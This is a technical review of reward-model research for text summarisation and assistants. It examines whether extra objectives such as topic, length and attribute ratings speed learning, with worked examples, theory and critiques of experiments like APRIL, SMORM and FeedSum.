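One design came from *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), a system that learns to summarise groups of news articles from readers' choices. Its reward model is a linear Bradley–Terry model whose inputs are 200 numbers describing the word pairs in a summary. APRIL adds this learned score to a hand-written score for covering the source without repetition, because after only ten choices the learned score alone did no better than the hand-written one. The other design, used by Ziegler and colleagues, was the usual language model with a head, which reads the document and summary together.

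The distance-based model had the highest average accuracy. The researchers think *APRIL*'s model was too simple and too closely tied to quality to learn all three objectives, while OpenAI's learned slowly because it was large. The amount of data supports their explanation for OpenAI's model. Ziegler and colleagues had up to 60,000 human choices for summarisation, whereas this test used 1,000 documents for each stage of training on BillSum and Livedoor and 2,000 on Reddit TIFU. The distance-based model may therefore have done best because the datasets were small, although an interactive system has to work with small datasets.

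Since all three models were trained on the same objectives, the comparison cannot show whether three objectives are better than one. A model could also have a high average accuracy but judge quality poorly. A model with accuracies of 99% on topic, 95% on length and 60% on quality would average 85%, while one with 80%, 80% and 75% would average 78%. The second would be more useful for choosing between two plausible summaries. A more direct test would compare models trained with and without the extra objectives on quality triples alone, but *Make The Most of Prior Data* does not report one.

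### Learning speed with and without the extra objectives

A separate experiment compared three objectives with one. The researchers trained one version of the distance-based model on all three kinds of triple and another on quality triples only, then used each to improve the summariser on Reddit TIFU. They measured progress with ROUGE-1, the overlap of single words with the reference summary. The summariser's score levelled off after fewer interactions with all three objectives than with quality alone.

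This result comes from one plotted comparison on one dataset. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, although the plots for its later experiments average five. The number matters because reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run. Ziegler and colleagues found a three-point ROUGE difference between two ways of collecting labels for news summaries, but warned that it could be largely noise.

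#### More training data

Each document yields three triples for the three-objective reward model and one for the quality-only model. The 2,000 Reddit documents would therefore give up to 6,000 triples for the first and 2,000 for the second, and the paper does not say whether the researchers matched the totals. Unless they did, the three-objective model also had more summaries to reconstruct and, for the same number of passes through the data, received three times as many updates. Training the quality-only model on more quality triples might have produced the same speed-up.

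#### Longer summaries

The length objective always prefers the longer summary, and longer summaries can score higher on ROUGE-1 without being better. The F-score version of ROUGE-1, which takes account of both missing and superfluous words, is

$$F = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{ref}} + n_{\text{sum}}}$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words and the other two terms are the lengths of the reference and the summary. Adding a sentence raises $F$ whenever the share of its words that add new matches is more than $F/2$. The summariser without reused documents reached a ROUGE-1 score of 26.0 on Reddit TIFU after 64 interactions. For a summary with an $F$ of 0.26, any extra sentence helps if more than 13% of its words match, and common words such as "the" and "was" count towards this. The recall version of ROUGE-1 counts only the share of the reference that the summary covers, so a longer summary can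 never score lower by adding a sentence.

A reward model that rewarded the summariser just for selecting more sentences could therefore have produced faster progress. The paper does not report how long the summaries became. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this effect in their own work and found that length explained about a third of the advantage of human feedback over supervised learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter models.

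#### ROUGE as both teacher and test

The oracle chose summaries by ROUGE and the researchers evaluated the results by ROUGE, so the experiment measured how quickly the summariser learned to score well on a word-matching metric. Gao and colleagues defended a similar oracle by citing evidence that ROUGE correlates well with human preferences. However, Ziegler and colleagues' labellers often disagreed with ROUGE, though their preference for copied sentences makes them imperfect judges too.

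Faster early progress is also weak evidence that a reward model is more accurate. In an experiment on positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained some policies directly on a known reward and others on a reward model that learned it from simulated choices. The policies trained on the reward model sometimes improved faster at first, even though that model could only approximate the known reward.

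#### What the topic triples could teach

An extractive summariser can select unimportant sentences, but it cannot produce a summary of a different document. Topic triples contain only the second mistake, so it is unclear why they would help. They may have helped by training the encoder to place each document near its own summary. The whole reward depends on the distance between document and summary, and quality triples train this less directly because both of their summaries belong to the same document. If this explanation is right, a reward model that processes the document and summary together might benefit much less. The paper does not test topic and length separately, so the topic triples may also have contributed nothing.

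### The gain from reusing old documents

The best-known numbers in *Make The Most of Prior Data* are for a different method, in which the researchers trained the summariser on each new document together with an old one from its original training data. They tried choosing old documents at random, those whose summaries received the lowest rewards, and those most similar to the new documents.

On Reddit TIFU, adding similar documents gave a ROUGE-1 score of 28.6 after 64 interactions, compared with 26.0 for new documents alone. On BillSum, the scores were 30.3 and 29.4 after 96 interactions. Adding similar documents increased training time from 2 hours 20 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes on Reddit TIFU, and from 50 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes on BillSum.

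Both versions of the summariser used the same kind of reward model, trained on topic, length and quality. The 2.6-point difference between them therefore comes from the old documents, not the extra objectives. The choice of documents mattered, since adding random ones made the summariser worse than adding none.

A reward model with three objectives was not enough for reliable learning in these experiments. When only four new documents were available, the summariser without old documents did not improve and eventually got worse. When new documents arrived one at a time, it did well at first but later became unstable and lost some of its gains.

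### A controlled repeat

A fair test of the extra objectives would give every reward model the same number of triples. For 2,000 documents, it could compare these training sets:

| Training set | Topic | Length | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only, small | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Quality only, matched | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Topic and quality | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
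| Length and quality | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| All three | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The additional quality triples could pair each reference with several machine summaries. If the matched quality set worked as well as all three objectives, the original speed-up probably came from the extra data. If length and quality worked as well as all three, the topic triples were unnecessary. The small set would show how much the number of triples matters by itself. Every model should get the same number of updates and reconstruct the same texts.

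A repeat of the experiment would need summaries of a fixed length, so that the summariser could not gain by selecting more sentences. Gao and colleagues used a target of 100 tokens for every summary. The repeat should cover all three datasets with several runs each, and the researchers should decide in advance what score counts as convergence.

The simulated readers would need more realistic errors too. People are most likely to misjudge two summaries of similar quality, but the oracle in this experiment was equally likely to err on any pair. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of error with *APRIL*. The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between its ranking of news summaries and the oracle's underlying scores after 100 choices. The system used its most effective method of selecting pairs to ask about.

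| Simulated reader | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Always chooses correctly | 0.418 |
| Picks at random 10% of the time | 0.386 |
| Picks at random 30% of the time | 0.330 |
| Errs more often on close pairs, mild version | 0.324 |
| Errs more often on close pairs, strong version | 0.225 |
| No choices, hand-written score only | 0.206 |

In the strong version, the reader chooses correctly only 62% of the time when two summaries differ by 0.5 on a scale where the best possible summary scores about 3. Results with a hundred such choices were barely better than with none. When readers are this unreliable, program-made topic and length triples might be more valuable, or they might outweigh the little information in the readers' choices. An experiment using an oracle with 10% uniform noise cannot show which is true. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019), a longer account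 of *APRIL*, measured the errors of real users and fitted a model to them, which a repeat of the experiment could use for its simulations.

People should also judge the final summaries, and even a small evaluation would help. Gao and colleagues had seven readers compare their system's summaries with those of an earlier method on three topics, and all seven preferred the new summaries every time. Three topics are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is at least some evidence that higher ROUGE scores matched readers' preferences.

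A limited search, which did not cover work from 2025 and 2026, found no replication of the speed-up. It found one later discussion of the experiment, in *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how developers use feedback to improve text generation. The survey describes the three objectives and the distance-based loss, but lists the experiment among those in which people gave feedback on several aspects of a text. In fact, programs built the topic and length triples, and a ROUGE calculation replaced the human reader in the interactive stage.

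## Why extra objectives can speed learning, and when they slow it

Extra objectives might help a reward model learn faster for four main reasons. They provide more labels per document, cover the obvious mistakes of an early policy, give the shared network more data to learn from, and make it clearer why one output beat another. The experiment with topic, length and quality triples could not distinguish between these explanations, but other research offers some evidence on each.

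### More labels per document

A label on a related objective is less useful than a label on quality itself because the two objectives differ slightly. How useful it is depends on how many quality labels the developer already has.

A simple example is estimating one number, such as how much readers' opinion of a summary falls when it contains a certain kind of error. Each quality label equals the true number plus random noise with a variance of 4, so the average of ten labels has an expected squared error of 4/10 = 0.4. A hundred labels on a related objective are equally noisy, but they centre on a value that is off by 0.3. Their average has an expected squared error of 4/100 + 0.3² = 0.13, so the related labels alone give a better estimate than the ten quality labels.

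If the two estimates are independent, the best weighted average of them has a squared error of

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.13}{0.4 + 0.13} \approx 0.10$$

This puts about a quarter of the weight on the quality labels. The table shows what happens as the developer collects more quality labels but keeps the same hundred related ones.

| Quality labels | Quality labels alone | Best weighted average | Every label counts equally | Half the weight on each average |
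|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 0.034 |

With 1,000 quality labels, the best weighting lowers the error by only 3%, and a fixed half-and-half mix makes it more than eight times as large. Counting every label equally does little harm here because there are only a hundred related labels. If a program made 10,000 related labels, ten for every quality label, counting every label equally would give an error of about 0.075. Extra objectives can therefore speed up early learning without lowering the final error, and they can raise it if their weight stays high.

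In practice, the developer does not know that the offset is 0.3. With ten quality labels, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.66, which is too large to distinguish that offset from zero.

The example also assumes the quality labels are right on average. If labellers' preference for length pushed their labels 0.2 too high, 1,000 labels would give an error of 0.044, and collecting more would barely help. Mixing quality and related labels equally would reduce the error to 0.014 if the related labels were 0.3 too low, but raise it to 0.074 if they were 0.3 too high. Extra objectives can therefore reduce the error that more quality labels would not remove, when they correct a consistent fault in those labels.

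Zhang and colleagues ran a test that nearly isolates the effect of extra labels. They averaged the attribute ratings in UltraFeedback to make preference pairs, then trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the pairs alone and another on the pairs and the ratings. The ratings covered the same answers, so they added detail but no new text. The preference head scored 52.9 on RewardBench without the ratings and 56.4 with them. Both scores are close to the 50 that guessing would give, so this is weak evidence.

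### Easy distinctions for an early policy

Suppose an early policy writes two summaries of each document, and 30% of its summaries are off-topic. Exactly one summary is off-topic in 42% of the pairs. If readers always prefer the on-topic summary, a reward model that recognises only the topic can rank all of those pairs correctly. Once the policy has improved and only 2% of its summaries are off-topic, recognising the topic is enough to rank only about 4% of the pairs. The reward model then needs to judge finer differences, which more topic labels would not teach it.

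Gooding and Mansoor compared easy and hard training pairs, treating agreement among annotators as a sign of difficulty. In one pair from their source data, all 22 annotators preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, about a road trip, they split 11 to 11. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on high-agreement and mixed sets of 2,000 comparisons each, as well as on a low-agreement set and a random set. The model trained on low-agreement pairs learned the slowest and was clearly the least accurate. The model trained on the mixed set learned the fastest and was the most accurate, which they compare to learning from a curriculum of easy and hard examples.

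This supports adding easy pairs to hard ones, but not replacing the hard ones. Pairs with low agreement also have noisier labels, and the label on an 11–11 split is effectively random. The slow learning may therefore not be due to difficulty alone. All the comparisons were about overall quality, so easy pairs about a different criterion, such as topic, may help less.

### More data for the shared network

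When several heads use the same network, labels for one objective can improve features that another objective also needs. Researchers call this multi-task learning, with each objective a task. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proves that with $T$ related tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

$$a + \frac{b}{T}$$

where $a$ reflects the cost of learning a task when the right features are already known and $b$ the cost of finding those features. With illustrative values of 100 for $a$ and 9,000 for $b$, a single task needs 9,100 labels, while three tasks need 3,100 each.

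Three tasks take 9,300 labels in total, slightly more than the 9,100 needed for one. Training on all three can still save money if a program supplies the topic and length labels cheaply, because people then need to provide only 3,100 quality labels.

A modern reward model probably saves fewer labels, because it starts from a pretrained language model that already has many useful features. If $b$ were only 300, three tasks would reduce the number of quality labels from 400 to 200. Baxter's examples also involve many more tasks than a reward model has objectives. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn to recognise 2,600 others.

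Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, separate the two costs more precisely. In a simple linear case, the inputs vary equally in $d$ dimensions, but all the tasks depend on the same $K$ features. With $m$ examples per task, and leaving out constants and a small term for statistical confidence, their bound on the error above the best possible is

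$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{mT}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{dm}}$$

The left-hand term is the error from learning the shared features, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The other term is the error from fitting each head, which shrinks only with more examples per task, so extra objectives cannot fully replace quality labels.

With very many tasks, this bound is about $\sqrt{K/d}$ times the usual bound for learning each task separately. It is ten times smaller if the tasks depend on ten features of 1,000-dimensional data, but only about 11% smaller if they depend on 800. Maurer and colleagues conclude that multi-task learning is not worth the extra computation when the data has few dimensions beyond those the tasks use.

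For tasks that consist of deciding which side of a plane a point lies on, the theory guarantees that learning the tasks together has an advantage over learning them separately when the number of tasks is far above $K^2d$, where $K$ is the number of features and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With ten features and 1,000 dimensions, that means far more than 100,000 tasks. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a handful of objectives will help, but they still may, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

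The bound also covers only the average error over all the tasks. Suppose a reward model's errors on topic and length each fell from 0.10 to 0.05 while its error on quality rose from 0.20 to 0.22. The average error would fall from 0.133 to 0.107, but the model would be worse for a developer who cares about quality.

### Less ambiguity about why an output won

If the winning summary is always both more accurate and longer, overall labels cannot show whether accuracy or length made it win, no matter how many labels there are. Accuracy ratings can help, as long as some of the rated summaries are accurate but short.

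Feedback on separate attributes has reduced the number of labels needed to control simulated robots and vehicles. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) let a user ask for a change in a named attribute, such as softer movement or smaller steps, instead of choosing between two clips. Each request rules out many interpretations of what the user wants. In four control tasks with nine attributes, users got the behaviour they wanted after about ten rounds of feedback, while the standard method needed hundreds of choices between clips.

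The ten rounds do not include the roughly 200 labelled clips needed to teach the system what the attributes mean. For a single user, that labelling could cancel much of the saving, but the system can reuse the attributes for later users. A request for smaller steps is also more informative than a rating because it indicates how the behaviour should change. The experiments did not involve text, so they support the general idea more than any particular saving for summaries.

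### A theorem about joint training

Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that SMORM, which trains a preference head and rating heads on one network, lowers the error of both kinds of head compared with training either alone. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Adding the ratings gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{I}_{\text{preferences}} + \Delta$$

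where $\Delta$ is the information from the ratings and cannot be negative. With large samples, the variance of the parameter estimates is proportional to the inverse of the information. For a model with one parameter, if preferences provide 10 units of information and ratings another 5, the variance falls from 1/10 to 1/15. Less variable parameters give less variable scores, so the error falls.

The argument assumes the model is correct. It sets the bias to zero, on the grounds that a large enough model with enough training is unbiased in the limit. In the earlier example, this would remove the offset of 0.3, so properly weighted related labels could only help. The theorem therefore leaves out the main reason an extra objective might do harm.

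It also needs the errors in the labels to be independent. In the paper's model, the errors in overall labels and attribute ratings are positively correlated, but its formula adds up the information from each head as though they were independent. Averaging two equally noisy labels of the same thing halves the variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A halo effect can produce this kind of correlation. So can making the preference pairs out of the ratings, because the same mistakes then appear in both losses.

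The third problem is that the theorem applies as the amount of data grows without limit, while the practical question is whether ratings help when there is little data. One of the paper's models has about 2 billion parameters and learned from 40,000 preference pairs and about 20,000 rated answers. That is too few labels to determine every parameter, so the information matrix has no inverse and the variance formula does not apply.

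If ratings mainly reduce variance, their benefit should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows. The table shows how many percentage points joint training added to the preference head's accuracy.

| Test | Model | Gain with 40,000 pairs | Gain with 400,000 pairs | Same ratings in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | 6.8 | 4.6 | no |
| RewardBench | Mistral 7B | 9.3 | 3.5 | no |
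| Held-out preferences | Gemma 2B | 4.1 | 3.9 | yes |

On RewardBench, the gain was smaller in the larger runs, but those runs also used GPT-4 ratings from UltraFeedback instead of human ratings from HelpSteer2. The baseline scores on that benchmark came from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gains. On held-out preferences, the gain hardly changed when the ratings stayed the same and the number of preference pairs grew tenfold. This may be because even 400,000 pairs leave plenty of variance for the ratings to reduce. The ratings may instead correct a consistent fault in the preferences, which more pairs of the same kind would not fix.

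### Conflicting objectives and limited capacity

Conflicting objectives can slow learning even if the model eventually learns them all. A gradient step towards one objective undoes part of the progress on the other, as with completeness and conciseness. The harm can last until the end of training. Learning four criteria at once, for example, lowered UniEval's final accuracy on all of them.

A larger shared network reduces the competition between objectives but can also remove the benefit of sharing. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) shows this for a linear model in which a shared layer produces features and each task has its own head. A single shared feature that captures faithfulness may be useless for conciseness. If there are at least as many features as tasks, each task can have its own, and the best solution can be the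 same as when the tasks are trained separately.

A language model's feature vector has far more dimensions than a reward model has objectives, so by this reasoning the objectives might not help each other. But the proof only shows that a solution without transfer exists. Training a pretrained network may lead to a different solution, and SMORM's gains suggest that it does.

Labels can also slow learning when they come from unsuitable texts. In one simulation, Wu and colleagues trained models on pairs of tasks with almost the same correct answer. Joint training helped when the inputs of both tasks varied in the same directions. When the inputs varied mostly in different directions, joint training hurt the target task until the other task had a large amount of data. Errors generated by a program pose a similar risk because they differ from the mistakes a modern policy makes.

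### Irrelevant attributes

An extra attribute may be unrelated to quality. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on Europe and gets a superficial list of bullet points, because bullet points often appeared in good answers in the training data. The CARMO system has a language model write criteria suited to each prompt before it scores the answers.

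One theorem compares two linear models that predict true quality from the same number of criteria. The first uses only relevant criteria, while the second includes some irrelevant ones. The second has a larger error, but only because its irrelevant criteria take the place of relevant ones. Suppose four uncorrelated criteria each explain 20% of the variation in quality, leaving 20% unexplained. If an irrelevant criterion, such as the number of bullet points, replaces one of them, 40% remains unexplained.

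Adding the bullet count as a fifth criterion would do much less harm, because an irrelevant attribute of this kind slows learning without changing the end result. With enough data, the model would learn to give it a weight of zero, and the unexplained share would still be 20%. Until then, estimating the unnecessary weight would add some error, about one percentage point with 20 labels and 0.01 points with 2,000.

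For a fair comparison, the relevant criteria must also be about equally informative. One criterion that explains 80% of the variation in quality, paired with a useless one, would predict quality better than two uncorrelated criteria that explain 20% each.

The theorem concerns criteria that the model uses as inputs to its overall score. SMORM instead trains separate heads to predict the attributes, and the system can compute the reward without those heads after training. A head that counts bullet points would then have no direct effect on the reward, but training it could still weaken features that the preference head depends on.

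A second theorem shows that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some possible measure of quality that no linear combination of those criteria can predict. We can infer little from this about how often a fixed list fails in practice, because the measure in the proof need not resemble anything people want. Gupta and colleagues say the two theorems are meant to explain how simpler methods can fail, not to refute how those methods perform in complex real-world settings.

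### Noisy ratings

Errors in the labels for one objective can spread to the others through the shared network. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that have the same correct answer but labels of different quality. Training on both equally passes noise from the poor labels into the shared model, and giving the cleaner task more weight reduces the damage. They developed a weighting method from this analysis and tested it on chest X-rays with several diagnoses per image, where it improved the average score by only 0.4 percentage points over equal weights.

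A smaller set of cleaner ratings sometimes trains a better reward model than a larger set. Zhang and colleagues trained models on attribute ratings alone, using either about 20,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2 or 240,000 answers rated by GPT-4. With Gemma 2B, the human ratings gave the higher score on RewardBench, 55.8 against 50.6, which the researchers cite as evidence that careful human ratings are valuable. With Mistral 7B, the GPT-4 ratings gave the higher score, 76.3 against 66.0. The datasets also differ in their prompts and attributes, so neither result shows the effect of label noise alone.

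The weight on the ratings matters too. With 40,000 preference pairs, the researchers tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on SMORM's rating loss. The preference head beat a model trained only on preferences at the three lower weights, which span a hundredfold range, but was slightly worse than that model at 10. Too much weight on the ratings cancelled their benefit, as in the half-and-half mix above.

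### Preference strength as an alternative

Developers can also learn more from each comparison without adding criteria. A preference pair records which output people preferred but not by how much, and the strength of the preference would help a reward model set its scores. If people strongly prefer summary A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared the two.

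Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, estimate this strength from information such as how quickly a labeller chose. Fast choices often reflect strong preferences, but some people are simply faster than others. The method therefore groups comparisons, for example by labeller, and ranks them by speed only within each group. Let $s_j$ be the reward model's score for the winner minus its score for the loser in the $j$-th fastest of $k$ comparisons. The loss for the group is

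$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

The loss is low when the winner of each comparison scores higher than the loser and the score gap is larger for faster choices. When the group has only one comparison, the loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss.

For two comparisons with gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, the ResponseRank loss is 0.94 if the labeller was faster on the pair with the larger gap and 1.67 if the labeller was slower on it. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.68 in both cases because it doesn't depend on speed. ResponseRank can therefore correct the size of a gap even when the model already ranks both pairs correctly.

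In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the times, not the change of loss. These tests used a small network and artificial items with known values. Real response times for summaries would be harder to interpret, because a labeller takes longer to read a long summary however strong the preference. Grouping the comparisons by length as well as by labeller could reduce this problem.

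Preference strength avoids the risk of training on an objective that differs from quality, but it gives less information about why a labeller chose one summary over another. A labeller may choose quickly because one summary contains an obvious falsehood or because the other looks more thorough. Only labels on separate criteria would distinguish these reasons. A developer who already collects comparisons can record response times with almost no extra effort, and could combine them with attribute ratings.

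## Several criteria against one overall score

When a reward model is trained on several criteria instead of one overall score, other things usually change too. The labels may be finer, more numerous, or drawn from more varied text, and any of these can improve a model by itself. Few experiments compare the two approaches directly, and most of those change at least two of these things at once.

### One score, three scores and finer scores

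In the FeedSum experiments, Song and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four kinds of feedback about summaries, using 92,000 preference pairs each time. The feedback was either one overall rating from a small language model, one overall rating from a large model, three ratings from the large model, or the large model's checks of sentences and key facts. They had also measured how well each of these four labelling methods agreed with people.

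They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities supply the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. Before training, every reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, then with a $\beta$ of 0.1 their rewards differ by 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

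When the feedback had three scores, the researchers averaged them to decide which summary was better, so the model never learned to predict faithfulness, completeness or conciseness separately. The experiment therefore tests whether using several criteria produces better overall labels, not whether a network benefits from learning several objectives.

The table shows the results. A language model scored summaries of 1,400 documents for the first four columns of figures, and people scored a smaller sample for the last one.

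| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average | Average, human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| One rating, small rater | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.787 |
| One rating, large rater | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.514 | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| Three ratings, large rater | 0.889 | 0.581 | 0.516 | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| Sentence and key-fact checks | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 | 0.879 |

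Replacing one rating with three raised the labels' correlation with human scores from 0.470 to 0.589, but the trained model's summaries were no better on average. The likely reason is that older, smaller summarisers still produced most of the rejected summaries (74% with one rating and 81% with three), so a modern model could learn little about its own mistakes from them.

The finer checks used the same three criteria and raised the average to 0.735. They also found more faults in modern models' summaries, which made up 69% of the rejected summaries. Because the pairs were selected separately with each kind of feedback, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from more precise scores and how much from harder pairs.

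The automatic evaluation favoured the finer feedback because it used the same kind of sentence and key-fact checks that had produced that feedback. The overall pattern was the same with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The finer feedback also ranked first in the human evaluation, though annotators judged only 70 summaries per model and used the same three percentages. None of the evaluations had readers simply choose the summary they preferred.

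These gains did not carry over to a reward model. When Song and colleagues trained one on the fine-grained feedback and optimised the policy against it with PPO, the average score was 0.619, below the untrained model's 0.632. They think the reward model, which was also based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, could not learn to score summaries accurately. PPO also needed a different training set-up, so the reward model may not be the only cause.

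### Training on one criterion at a time

The researchers also used the fine-grained scores to train a separate policy for each criterion. They then merged these three policies by averaging the changes that training had made to their parameters, much as Rewarded Soup does.

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
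| Completeness only | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Conciseness only | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |
| Three policies merged | 0.902 | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.700 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

Training on conciseness alone gave a higher average than training on all three criteria, but the summaries were less complete. For a document with ten key facts, the average summary would cover about five, compared with six after training on all three. The higher average depends on giving the criteria equal weight. If conciseness counts less than three-quarters as much as each of the others, the policy trained on all three scores higher.

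Training on faithfulness alone matched the average score of the combined training, mostly because it also raised conciseness from 0.450 to 0.686. Sentences that wander from the key facts may be more likely to contain errors, so a policy that learns to avoid errors would write fewer such sentences. Training on completeness alone made both faithfulness and conciseness slightly worse.

Using several criteria therefore did not raise the average above what one well-chosen criterion achieved, but it did prevent the declines that a single objective would have caused in other criteria. Training on the combined score improved all three criteria, and merging the policies improved them by less. The trade-off is not specific to DPO, because completeness also fell to 0.483 when the researchers trained the model to imitate the most concise summary of each document.

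### Ratings and preferences from different data

For general assistants, Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on preferences alone, on attribute ratings alone, and on both together with SMORM. They used 400,000 preference pairs and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings in the larger setting, and 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2's human ratings in the smaller one. The table shows RewardBench scores. For the rating heads, the reward is the mean of the attribute scores.

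| Base model and setting | Preferences only | Ratings only | Both, preference head | Both, rating heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

In the larger setting, the Gemma model trained on ratings scored little better than chance, while the one trained on preferences scored 68.2. Mistral learned equally well from either dataset, so Gemma's poor result does not reflect a general weakness of ratings.

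The joint model's preference head beat both kinds of separately trained models in every row. However, the joint model learned from both datasets, while each separate model learned from only one. A fair test of the ratings would give the preference-only model extra preference pairs about the rated answers.

The experiment that took both the ratings and the preference pairs from UltraFeedback comes closer to this. Training on the ratings alone gave a score of 50.0, which was 2.9 points below training on the pairs alone. In the larger setting, the gap for Gemma was 17.6 points. Much of Gemma's gap may therefore come from differences between the datasets, although the base model also changed and both scores in the UltraFeedback experiment were close to guessing.

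#### Style attributes in the average

The rating-only models were also at a disadvantage because they took a plain mean of their scores. HelpSteer2 includes ratings for complexity and verbosity, so this rewards an answer for being more complex and verbose. That matters on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice small differences in content and ignore style. In its "normal" pairs, both answers have the same style, but one contains an error.

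Zhang and colleagues measured how much higher a HelpSteer2 rating model scored the correct answer than the wrong one in these pairs, then repeated the test after joint training with 40,000 preference pairs. The differences below are normalised, with variances in brackets.

| Attribute | Ratings only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.83) | 0.43 (0.62) |
| Correctness | 0.00 (1.55) | 0.43 (0.68) |
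| Coherence | 0.07 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.41) |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.29) | −0.02 (0.11) |
| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.01 (0.08) |

The complexity scores should have been nearly equal within each pair, but they varied more than the helpfulness scores and could easily determine which answer won. Joint training removed most of that variation. Leaving the style attributes out of the mean would have helped less, because the correctness head did not, on average, score the correct answer higher until the model was also trained on preferences. Across the four rows of the RewardBench table, joint training raised the rating heads' RM-Bench scores by 2.3 to 12.4 points.

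The choice of weights also had a large effect. The Mistral model from the smaller setting scored 79.9 on RewardBench with the plain mean and 89.0 with a gating layer like ArmoRM's. Zhang and colleagues point out that the higher score beats that of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, but the margin is only 0.2 points, and the larger model's training data did not include the 40,000 preference pairs.

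### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares attribute ratings with preference labels on the same text. Annotators rated both answers to a prompt on five attributes, then said which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on each kind of label.

| Labels | RewardBench | Difficult chat only |
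|---|---|---|
| Five attribute ratings | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Preference, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Preference, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |

The top two rows give the clearest test of the number of criteria, because the answers, annotators and rating scale were the same. Adding correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity lowered the overall score by 0.6 points. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, which gives each score a sampling error of about half a point, so the result is consistent with no effect but hard to reconcile with a large benefit. The five-attribute model did best on difficult chat, where the model has to pick the better of two good answers, but it did worse than the helpfulness model in the other three categories.

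These annotators rated helpfulness and correctness almost identically, so the four extra attributes added much less than four independent criteria would have. The base model was also very capable, and a smaller model might gain more from training on specific attributes.

Preference strength helped more than the extra attributes. The researchers multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3:

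$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair in which one answer was much better has three times the influence of a pair with a slight preference. This weighting raised the score by 1.2 points without adding a criterion. Another loss, which used the strength of the preference as a required gap between the two answers' scores, gave no improvement, so the benefit depends on how training uses that strength.

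The preference dataset was smaller than the ratings dataset. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference, which made the labels cleaner but left 6,766 pairs for training, or about 13,500 answers. HelpSteer2 has ratings for about 20,000. The researchers also found that pairs made by subtracting ratings worked less well than preferences collected directly, which is a reason for caution about experiments that create their pairs from ratings.

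Annotators also wrote down why they preferred an answer, and a model might learn several criteria from these reasons. A model trained to write such a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained to give only the choice scored 90.0. Writing a convincing explanation may be harder than judging the answers, and this result is only weak evidence about labels that score each criterion separately.

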